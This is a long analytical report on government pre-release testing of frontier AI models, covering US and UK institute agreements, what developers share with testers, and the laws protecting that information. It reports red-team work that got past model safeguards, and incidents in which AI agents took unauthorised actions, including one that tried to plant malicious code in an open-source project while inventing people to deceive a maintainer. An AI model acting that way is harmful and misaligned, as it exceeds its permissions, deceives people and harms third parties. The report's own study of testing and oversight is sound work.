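The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan, but agreeing did not commit them to submitting any particular model. Later in August, Defense One found nothing in Kosiba's remarks showing that the programme was fully running or that companies had begun providing models through it. The framework has security conditions, and it was unclear in August whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

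Duball reported that Trump called the September commitment on internal controls and audits "morally binding". The commitment is not an agreement to give the government access to models.

### The agreements compared

In this table, "not public" means that the parties have not disclosed the terms in their announcements. They may still have agreed on some.

| Agreement | Access and timing | Confidentiality and use | Binding force and exit | Full text public? |
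|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 16 companies, from July 2023 | External testing before release, with no named government tester | No promises by the government | Voluntary | Yes |
| Bletchley understanding, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, November 2023 | State-led testing before release | No detailed terms | Not binding | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic with the US institute, August 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Not public | Not public; since renegotiated | No |
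| Anthropic with the UK, February 2025 | Continued research, with no promise of early access | None | Not binding; no end date | Yes |
| OpenAI with the UK, July 2025 | Possible programme for sharing technical information | None | Not binding; no end date | Yes |
| Google DeepMind with the UK, December 2025 | "Priority technical access", timing unspecified | Privacy law only | Not binding; 36 months | Yes |
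| Google DeepMind with the UK institute on research, December 2025 | Proprietary models, data and ideas | Not public | Not public | No |
| Microsoft with the UK institute, 2026 | Research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Not public | Not public | No |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI with the US institute, May 2026 | Tests before and after release | Not public | Not public | No |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3, June 2026 | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Six protections, undefined | Voluntary for companies; no enforceable rights | Yes |
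| August 2026 framework | Closed, nearly finished models, for up to 30 days | Not public | Voluntary | No |

### What a non-binding memorandum achieves

A sceptic might say these memoranda achieve very little. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called OpenAI's British memorandum "nebulous" and noted that it does not bind either side. The government could accept a better offer from Anthropic the next day. None of the three published memoranda has or needs an exit procedure, because either side can simply stop.

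The dates support part of this criticism. The UK institute was testing Google DeepMind's models two years before the company's memorandum, and it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet about eight months before Anthropic's memorandum, so the published memoranda can't have caused this early access. They may have helped it continue, but we can't know what would have happened without them.

Companies have also shared sensitive material with UK AISI without a published binding agreement. The institute says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its evaluations. If confidentiality contracts cover this sharing, they may matter more than the memoranda.

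A memorandum can still make cooperation easier inside an organisation. When a government tester asks for access, an engineer at the company can point to a document that the chief executive signed instead of arguing the case again. Officials can also cite it to justify staff time and the purchase of secure equipment.

Publishing a promise also gives both sides something to lose by breaking it. If Google DeepMind stopped giving the UK institute priority access, journalists and members of Parliament could ask why. This works best when the promise is specific. It would be much harder to embarrass OpenAI over a programme that its memorandum mentions only as a possibility. If an agreement is unpublished, outsiders may not know when someone has broken it.

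The August 2026 framework relies instead on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to a person familiar with the discussions quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The British memorandum with Google DeepMind contains an assurance that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts. Nobody has reported a similar assurance in the American framework. A developer that sells to federal agencies, and that saw the government put export controls on Anthropic's models in June, may not feel entirely free to refuse.

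## What companies hand over and what they hold back

"Access" to a model can mean anything from a login to a copy of its weights. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let his government test their models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that his officials were still working out what the phrase meant, because they had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details.

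The officials asked for the weights, and the companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and they feared that if one government got the weights, many others, including undemocratic ones, would ask for them too. The officials soon realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

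### The ladder of disclosure

There are several levels of access between a chat interface and the model's weights. The table ranks them roughly by how much a company stands to lose, but companies don't have to grant them in that order. A developer might explain the safeguards on a released model in detail but refuse to show anyone an early checkpoint of the next one.

| What the company shares | What a tester can learn | What it may cost the company |
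|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access through an interface | How the model and its safeguards respond to a customer | Very little, if the model is already public |
| An early checkpoint | What a coming model can do, while there is still time to change it | Rivals could hear about the model, and testing could delay the launch |
| A reduced-safeguard version | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals | Anyone who stole access could misuse it |
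| The model's written reasoning | How it reached an answer, and whether it recognised the test | Rivals could train their own models on it |
| Safeguard designs | Where the defences are most likely to fail | Attackers could use the same information |
| Training details | Whether the model has seen the test questions before, and which behaviour the training rewarded | Rivals could copy the methods |
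| Records of internal incidents | How the model and its safeguards have failed in practice | Lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity |
| Models used only inside the company | How far the company is ahead of what the public has seen | Its research lead and its plans become known |
| Weights | What happens inside the model, and how it behaves after retraining | A leak would be permanent |

Even the most basic access took some negotiation in Britain. When testers connect to a company's computers, its employees may be able to watch, and some researchers worried that a company could then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. They asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous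 ones. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed advice about harmless viruses could do the same for dangerous ones.

Model versions with reduced safeguards can cause trouble even if nobody steals them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) described cyber tests in which the UK institute switched on internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute stressed that the set-up did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic nevertheless paused some external cyber evaluations,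 so testers lost some access.

Written reasoning can come from the model under test or from a second model that monitors it for misuse. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had let British testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors. A tester whose request is blocked normally learns only that it failed, but with the monitor's reasoning the tester can also see why it was flagged. OpenAI did not mention sharing the hidden reasoning of its main models, which would probably interest rivals more.

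Anthropic gave government testers extensive information about its safeguard designs. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received details of the architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and the detailed rules on which requests to block. They could also see live scores from the company's classifiers, programs that estimate whether a message is harmful. The scores showed how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding. Anthropic found that testers with this information could concentrate on promising targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

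Neither company mentioned giving the institutes its training data, training methods or records of internal incidents, though they may have done so privately. Some incidents do become public. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions. But publishing a report after the event is different from telling officials while the company is still investigating.

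The US institute has received at least some unreleased models. NIST did not say whether the developers were already using them internally or only preparing to launch them. This matters because most of the agreements tie testing to a release, so a company could use a powerful model internally for six months before the usual reason for testing it arose.

TIME reported in January 2025 that the UK institute lacked the infrastructure, expertise and model access to examine the weights. Irving thought that some experiments were possible only at the companies, at least with the access the institute had then. Of access to the weights, he said, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future."

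### The access dispute of early 2024

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit, companies complained that British testing was too slow and its purpose unclear. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release and that the institute was putting this into practice.

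By April, Politico had reported that Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to its models before release but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. People at other companies mentioned the risks of leaking intellectual property and delaying launches.

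On 17 April 2024, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, whether the institute had received the models that companies were about to release. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records that she said the institute was testing models before and after deployment, but that she couldn't name them because this was "highly commercially sensitive information".

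In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the reported difficulties "a major concern" if the reports were accurate. It wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The government replied that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

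The official statements and the Politico report are compatible. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute described "real engagement" from leading companies but mentioned only one frontier model it had tested before deployment. This was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later revealed that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before launch and, according to two people with knowledge of the matter, had found no significant new risks. The other early tests TIME listed were of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released after the dispute. So it seems one company was giving access in early 2024 and two more followed within the year.

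It is less clear whether the others had broken a promise by then, because the summary of the Bletchley summit named no models and set no dates. Some readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doubted that there had ever been a firm commitment. Another thought it odd that, if there hadn't been, none of the companies had said so when journalists asked.

In January 2026 the government still would not say which models the institute could access, and a minister refused to give a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This secrecy probably makes companies more comfortable with sharing, but it also means outsiders cannot tell which companies refuse, so refusing does little harm to a company's reputation.

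### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave the developers their first findings before release. According to their report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried the model on practice tasks and looked for faults in their own set-up that might make it seem less capable than it was. They then fixed the faults they found, ran the full set of tests and wrote up the results.

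| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Length of access | "Limited period" | "Limited period" |
| American test of 40 cyber challenges | Solved 32.5%; best comparison model 35% | Solved 45%; best comparison model 35% |
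| British cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | Solved 36%; best comparison model 29% | Solved 46%; best comparison model 46% |

Neither report gives the number of days, so it is hard to judge how thorough the tests could have been. Both warn that real users will probably discover techniques the testers missed.

The Claude test included all the comparison models from the o1 test, and none of them solved more than 36% of the British apprentice tasks. In the o1 test, the best of them solved 46%. The British testers had probably made small changes to how they ran or scored the tasks between the two tests, so the two columns should not be compared.

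NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the US institute got past Claude's safeguards with most of the publicly available jailbreaks it tried. The UK institute also routinely got past the version of the safeguards it was given. Anthropic's decision to release the model did not contradict the testers, who had said their results should not be read as a judgement on whether it was safe to release.

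When a company shares an early version of a model, tests may understate the model's dangers. In the o1 test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that their copy lacked some of the safety measures planned for the public release and had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. They added ways for it to recover from errors, but noted that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

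The UK institute did not publish its biology findings from these tests of Claude, so the only public results in that area are American. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1 attempting the cyber challenges. By the end of 2024, an intelligence agency had already seen how an unreleased model behaved, through an agreement with a standards agency.

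### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, and within days made it available to all free users. Google published a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, 22 days after the March release and added details of specific evaluations on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

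Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the March release.

The letter relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, cites two of them in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google had run its own tests before release, so it could argue under this wording that British testing wasn't necessary at that stage.

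The second commitment gives the complaint a firmer basis. Google had promised to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing its models. According to Fortune (2025), it did not answer in April when asked whether either government's institute had received the model. The commitments do allow companies to withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. A yes or no would probably have done neither. But British ministers had cited commercial reasons for refusing to say which models their institute was testing, so Google could have pointed to their example.

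Part of the disagreement was about when a model counts as deployed. Google's head of product for Gemini said the company would publish a model card when the model left its experimental stage. The letter asked Google to accept that deployment begins when the public can use a model. Without an agreed definition, a company can promise testing "before deployment" and still let millions of people use the model first.

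The British government did not join in the criticism. When asked about Google's compliance in July 2025, a minister said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Google seems to have shared its next major model earlier, since the parliamentary question that prompted the "running commentary" answer was worded as though the institute had tested Gemini 3 before deployment.

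### What deeper access found

OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of working with the two institutes on 12 September 2025. In both accounts, the testers attacked a safeguard, the company strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The joint tests of 2024 were each a single examination before a launch.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the company responded by changing its products, its enforcement and the training of its classifiers. By the end, the institute judged that developing a general way around the safeguards required sophisticated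 techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

The US institute looked at ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for a user on a computer. It found two security flaws that seemed harmless at first because other protections blocked their use. Its staff then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

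Anthropic also reported fixing individual weaknesses. One of the testers' discoveries led it to redesign its safeguard architecture, because a narrow fix would have left similar weaknesses open.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which chose the examples and had already fixed the faults. NIST (2025) did endorse their accounts, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described the in-depth access as necessary for the work. The evidence includes no comparison with equally skilled testers who had less access. OpenAI also pointed out that real attackers would not have the testers' inside information, so some of the failures the testers found would be much harder for anyone else to reach.

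The US institute's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 doesn't show how common such deep access is. The figure covers tests before and after release, and NIST has not broken it down by company or type of access. A brief test through an interface would count the same as a project like these.

### What governments give back

Companies receive the testers' findings and the help of people with skills the companies may lack. Anthropic highlighted governments' deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of likely threats. Findings about a safeguard are fairly easy to share because the company already knows how the safeguard works, but classified knowledge about weapons is much harder to share.

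Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, produced a classifier that helps to identify nuclear misuse of Claude. The classifier can apply officials' judgement about which questions are worrying without the company's engineers having to learn all the reasons behind it. This separation of judgement from reasons can't be perfect, because someone able to send the classifier thousands of questions might work out roughly where the officials had drawn the line.

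Anthropic has used the classifier on real conversations with Claude and reported that early data suggested it was working well. The company also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Information from the government would then help Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic presumably accepted this because a nuclear incident involving any company's model would be bad for all developers.

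The British practice of asking about harmless viruses gives companies less, because they don't find out which details worry the government.

### Why companies draw the line where they do

OpenAI and Anthropic have shared reduced-safeguard versions and lists of known weaknesses with the institutes more freely than most other material, even though these are among the most useful to someone trying to do serious harm. This suggests that fear of enabling such harm is not the main reason companies hold things back. The danger affects how they share more than whether they share. For example, they may limit access to trusted testers. The weights are an exception, since a stolen copy would be dangerous and impossible to recall.

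Fear of rivals is a better explanation for withholding the most sensitive information than for withholding the rest. Training methods would be valuable to any competitor, and model weights even more so. There is no public sign that companies have given their training methods to either institute.

Many of the disputes arose because companies were more willing to let officials see their models than to wait for their tests. In 2024 companies pressed the UK institute to hurry, and some worried that testing would slow their launches. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro after release, when it said it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

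The evidence about regulation is mixed. In 2024, Meta objected to answering to a second country. OpenAI has called for a single national regime in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced systems and the US institute is strengthened. This suggests that OpenAI probably does not fear all official scrutiny, though it may prefer one federal examiner it already knows to different rules in every state.

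Fear of regulation could still matter a great deal for internal incidents, because disclosing one might prompt an investigation. But when a company keeps quiet about an incident, outsiders usually don't know there was anything to share, so the public record probably understates this motive.

A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that companies share what helps them. If a tester finds a hole in a safeguard, the developer gets a better product, so sharing the design brings a large gain within weeks. Sharing details of training might help officials understand where AI is heading, but the developer would get little in return. This explanation doesn't cover every case. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testing before its 2026 release, although the institute had tested its predecessor, and neither side has publicly explained why.

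## How law protects what a company hands over

Congress has not passed a law specifically about the information that frontier developers give to government testers. Developers depend instead on general laws about business secrets and cybersecurity, which courts have mostly interpreted in disputes about other industries, such as groceries, pesticides and nuclear power. These laws are fairly good at keeping a company's information from the public, but they do much less to limit how officials use it.

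Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak that makes its unreleased model help produce a dangerous virus. In a memo to the US institute, the developer describes the model, explains the jailbreak and admits that managers ignored a warning about it for a month. The company's lawyers mark every page "confidential", but the institute has made no promise about this particular memo.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

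The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including journalists and rival companies, ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that came from outside the federal government and is privileged or confidential.

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning here than in general trade secret law. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the definition comes from a 1983 case about the Food and Drug Administration and covers secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes and devices that a business uses to make its products. A training method might qualify, but a description of a weakness probably wouldn't, so the company would have to argue that the memo is confidential commercial information.

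For over forty years, courts usually asked whether releasing a company's information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops received in food stamp payments, and a grocery trade association fought the release. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

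The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Department of Justice guidance issued that October does not currently require one (McCarthy, Wolff and Sterling, 2019, *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader*). The developer would still be wise to ask for a written assurance, since a later court could rule that it is essential.

The memo also has to count as commercial, which is less obvious for a document about safety. The closest precedent is probably *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a dispute over safety reports that the nuclear power industry had voluntarily given its regulator. A federal appeals court accepted that the reports were commercial because news of safety problems could affect the power companies' finances. In 1992 it ruled that the regulator could withhold them.

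Justice Stephen Breyer, who partly dissented in *Argus Leader*, would have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment. His test could have exposed the passage about the ignored warning.

Harm still matters because of an amendment Congress passed in 2016. Under the amendment, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure (quoted in training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals, 2022). Judges disagree about what that interest is. In 2019, a federal judge in California decided that the loss of privacy was enough harm. In a case about a company's application for accelerated approval of a drug, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2022) looked instead for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

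The stricter reading still protects a lot. In August 2026 a district court let the Agriculture Department withhold parts of an accounting method and a production plan that Tyson Foods had submitted for a climate-friendly beef label. The judge found that release would foreseeably harm Tyson's competitive position, according to Law.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The developer could make a similar argument about the design details in its memo, but it might struggle to do so for the ignored warning. FOIA also requires agencies to release any non-exempt passage they can reasonably separate from the exempt ones.

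The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that *Argus Leader* could make some companies more willing to give information to the government. That seems plausible for developers, although they have many concerns besides FOIA.

### Penalties for officials

An agency can often choose to release a record even when a FOIA exemption applies. The Trade Secrets Act usually removes that choice for business information, because it covers roughly the same material as FOIA's Exemption 4. The Act makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose such information "to any extent not authorized by law", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. An official who violates it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job, according to PolicyRisk's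 *Title 18, §1905*.

The Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information, though they can't sue under the Act itself. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to warn companies before most such releases, so the developer would normally have time to object. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* advises companies to explain how they kept the information private and what assurances they received.

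The Act does not appear to cover most staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which the US institute draws on for AI testing. It applies to federal officers and employees and a few other groups, but private contractors operate nearly all of the laboratories. A developer would need to check that the laboratory's contract, or an agreement with the scientists themselves, requires them to keep the developer's information secret.

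### Cooperative research agreements

Exemption 4 protects what a company gives the government, but it may not cover what government testers discover on their own. If the institute's staff tried the jailbreak and found a more dangerous variant, their report would not simply be information obtained from the company.

A cooperative research and development agreement can fill this gap. A 1986 law lets federal laboratories sign these agreements with companies to do joint research. The laboratory may not disclose confidential commercial information that the company brings to the project. It can also protect the results of the joint work from disclosure, including under FOIA, for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. That is more than long enough for a jailbreak that engineers can fix in a week, but it may be too short for a finding about how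 to make a virus, although other exemptions could apply by then.

NIST used this kind of agreement for the consortium of companies and researchers it set up to support the institute's early work. Its unpublished agreements with individual developers may or may not offer the same protection.

### Laws about critical infrastructure and cyber threats

Two other statutes restrict how the government uses information as well as whether it discloses it. The first is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which encourages companies to tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. If a company submits information voluntarily and asks for protection, officials may not release it under FOIA. They also need the company's written consent to use it directly in a civil lawsuit or for purposes outside the Act. These limits have exceptions for criminal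 investigations and for Congress, and the government can still use the same facts if it gets them another way.

The virus memo would probably not qualify, because it has little to do with infrastructure and the company sent it to the Commerce Department. A warning that a model could break into a power station's software would have a better chance if the company sent it to Homeland Security.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more useful to developers. It covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which include descriptions of security flaws and ways to exploit them. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists a FOIA exemption, limits on liability for sharing, and a rule that sharing does not waive legal privilege. Federal agencies may use the information only for purposes listed in the Act, such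 as cybersecurity and preventing serious physical or economic harm. Governments generally may not use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though they may use it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

The Act deals with threats to information systems and the data in them, so it may not cover every jailbreak. The two flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent fit well, because an attacker could have used them to take control of computers. A jailbreak that only produces instructions for making a biological virus doesn't obviously threaten any computer. The protection from lawsuits also normally requires the company to share through a process run by Homeland Security, so emailing the institute might not be enough.

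The Act may also expire within days. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods with gaps in between. In February 2026, President Trump signed a law that extended it retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

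Thirty-five business groups asked Congress in November to renew the Act for another ten years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal, and the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with a provision on free speech. If the Act lapses, information that companies have already shared under it stays protected, but anything they share afterward would not be.

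### When the government has to pay

The chemical company Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Whether there had been a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted its data:

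- Before October 1972, the law made no explicit promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. Disclosing the data could be a taking, and so could using it to assess a rival's product without Monsanto's permission.
- After that, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Those that still submitted it had accepted the terms.

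*Monsanto* is one of the few American precedents that treat misuse inside the government as a possible wrong. But the Court held that the Trade Secrets Act gave the company no assurance against internal use, because the Act punishes only disclosure. The usual remedy is money, so Monsanto could seek compensation but could not use the Fifth Amendment to stop the agency from releasing the data.

The developer would have a weak claim over its memo, because the institute promised nothing specific and a court might doubt that an unrepaired flaw is a trade secret. The developer could not rely on Executive Order 14409, because the order creates no enforceable rights. It would want an explicit promise in a contract, though the unpublished August 2026 framework may already contain one.

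### Who could read the memo

The rules work out differently for each person or body that might want the memo.

| Possible reader | How they might get it | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist | FOIA request | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act | Officials withhold the technical parts; the ignored warning is less certain |
| A rival | FOIA request | The same as for a journalist | The same |
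| Congress | Committee request or subpoena | FOIA gives no authority to withhold from Congress | A committee can probably get it |
| A court | Subpoena to the institute or the company | Rules on evidence in lawsuits | A judge may order disclosure and limit who sees it |
| Another agency | The institute forwards it | The Trade Secrets Act allows disclosure that other law authorises | Few legal obstacles |
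| A regulator | The institute forwards it, or the regulator asks the company | No general limit on use | The regulator can act on it |

An official who leaked the memo to a journalist could go to prison, but the First Amendment would probably protect the journalist if they had played no part in the leak and the information they published was of public concern.

Congress can keep information secret if it chooses, and courts generally presume that its committees will handle business information responsibly. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned about it outside Congress. A member who read the jailbreak into the record would have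 the same protection.

The institute's copy may not matter much in a lawsuit, because anyone suing the company over harm caused by the model could demand the company's own copy. Marking it "confidential" would not prevent this, though a judge could allow only the lawyers and expert witnesses to see it. If the memo contained legal advice, sending it to the government could even leave the company worse off, because most federal courts would treat the voluntary disclosure as giving up the right to keep that advice from opponents.

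A company that reports its weaknesses to the US institute may be closer to a regulator than it expects, because the Commerce Department houses both the institute, which wants such reports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can restrict technology exports. The bureau imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, apparently after another company warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). No public evidence suggests that the institute supplied the tip, but none of the general disclosure laws would clearly have stopped it from passing similar information to the bureau.

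### Britain, the European Union and California

If the company sent the memo to the UK institute, a journalist could request it under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Several exemptions might apply:

- Section 41 covers information that someone gave in confidence, if releasing it would let them win a case for breach of confidence.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests. Officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure.
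- Section 24 covers information that officials need to withhold to safeguard national security, again subject to the public interest.
- Section 23 covers information that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, with no such balancing.

British law also offers a better basis for a use limit. A company can sue for breach of confidence over unauthorised use as well as disclosure. In 2016, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a senior tax official had acted unlawfully when he told two journalists about a businessman's tax affairs off the record. The judges endorsed a broader principle that a public body which receives confidential information for one purpose should not generally use it for another. A developer might rely on this if officials took a memo meant for safety testing and used it in a commercial negotiation. It would be harder to object if they used it to prevent an attack,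 since courts allow disclosure and use that serve a strong enough public interest.

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data that they strictly need to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect that data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. But that purpose includes enforcing the Act, so Article 78 does little to protect a company that admits a violation from enforcement.

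California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and exempts those reports from the state's public records law. State officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The exemption keeps journalists from getting the reports, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using them against the company.

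### Writing a limit on use

A House amendment proposed in June 2026 would set a stricter rule, requiring that information businesses submit to the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission under its terms be "used solely for" a stated purpose (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Officials would also have no discretion to release it under FOIA. A similar clause in an access agreement could limit the institute to testing a model and helping the company fix it.

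The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier AI, has been in committee since July 2026. It would create an under secretary in the Commerce Department and license private organisations to assess the largest developers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) reports that the bill would exempt these organisations' assessment reports from FOIA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the under secretary to write rules for processing sensitive information securely and protecting trade secrets.

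But the bill's sponsors want the government to act on what it learns. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. A strict limit on how the government uses the information would defeat this part of the bill. Lawmakers could instead protect companies from penalties for weaknesses they report promptly, while still letting officials restrict the model.

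### When the government classifies the results

Classification is the strongest legal protection against disclosure. Exemption 1 of FOIA covers properly classified information, and judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. But everyone, including the company's own employees, needs a security clearance and an official reason to see classified material.

Suppose the NSA tries the jailbreak from the memo in a classified setting and finds that it also makes the model better at attacking military networks. The engineers who have to repair the model may not have clearances. The company has no right to the full result, but officials could give the engineers an unclassified summary, or tell a few cleared employees, who could then suggest a repair without explaining why.

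Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design nuclear weapons can be classified from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it. The US government relied on this idea in 1979 to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. If an AI model produced a similar design during a test, the government could argue that the transcript on the company's own computers was already classified. The company might then need permission to show it to its own safety staff.

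## How testing is secured against leaks

A law can punish an official for leaking a training method, but it can't make the method secret again. Security measures help prevent leaks by limiting what each side receives. If a tester never holds a copy of the weights, the company doesn't need the tester to promise to guard them.

The AI Security Institute pointed out in 2024 that government testers can build national security information into their evaluations. A good arrangement therefore has to hide the test questions from the company as well as the model's weights from the government.

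### Four places to run a test

How much each side has to trust the other depends on where the model runs.

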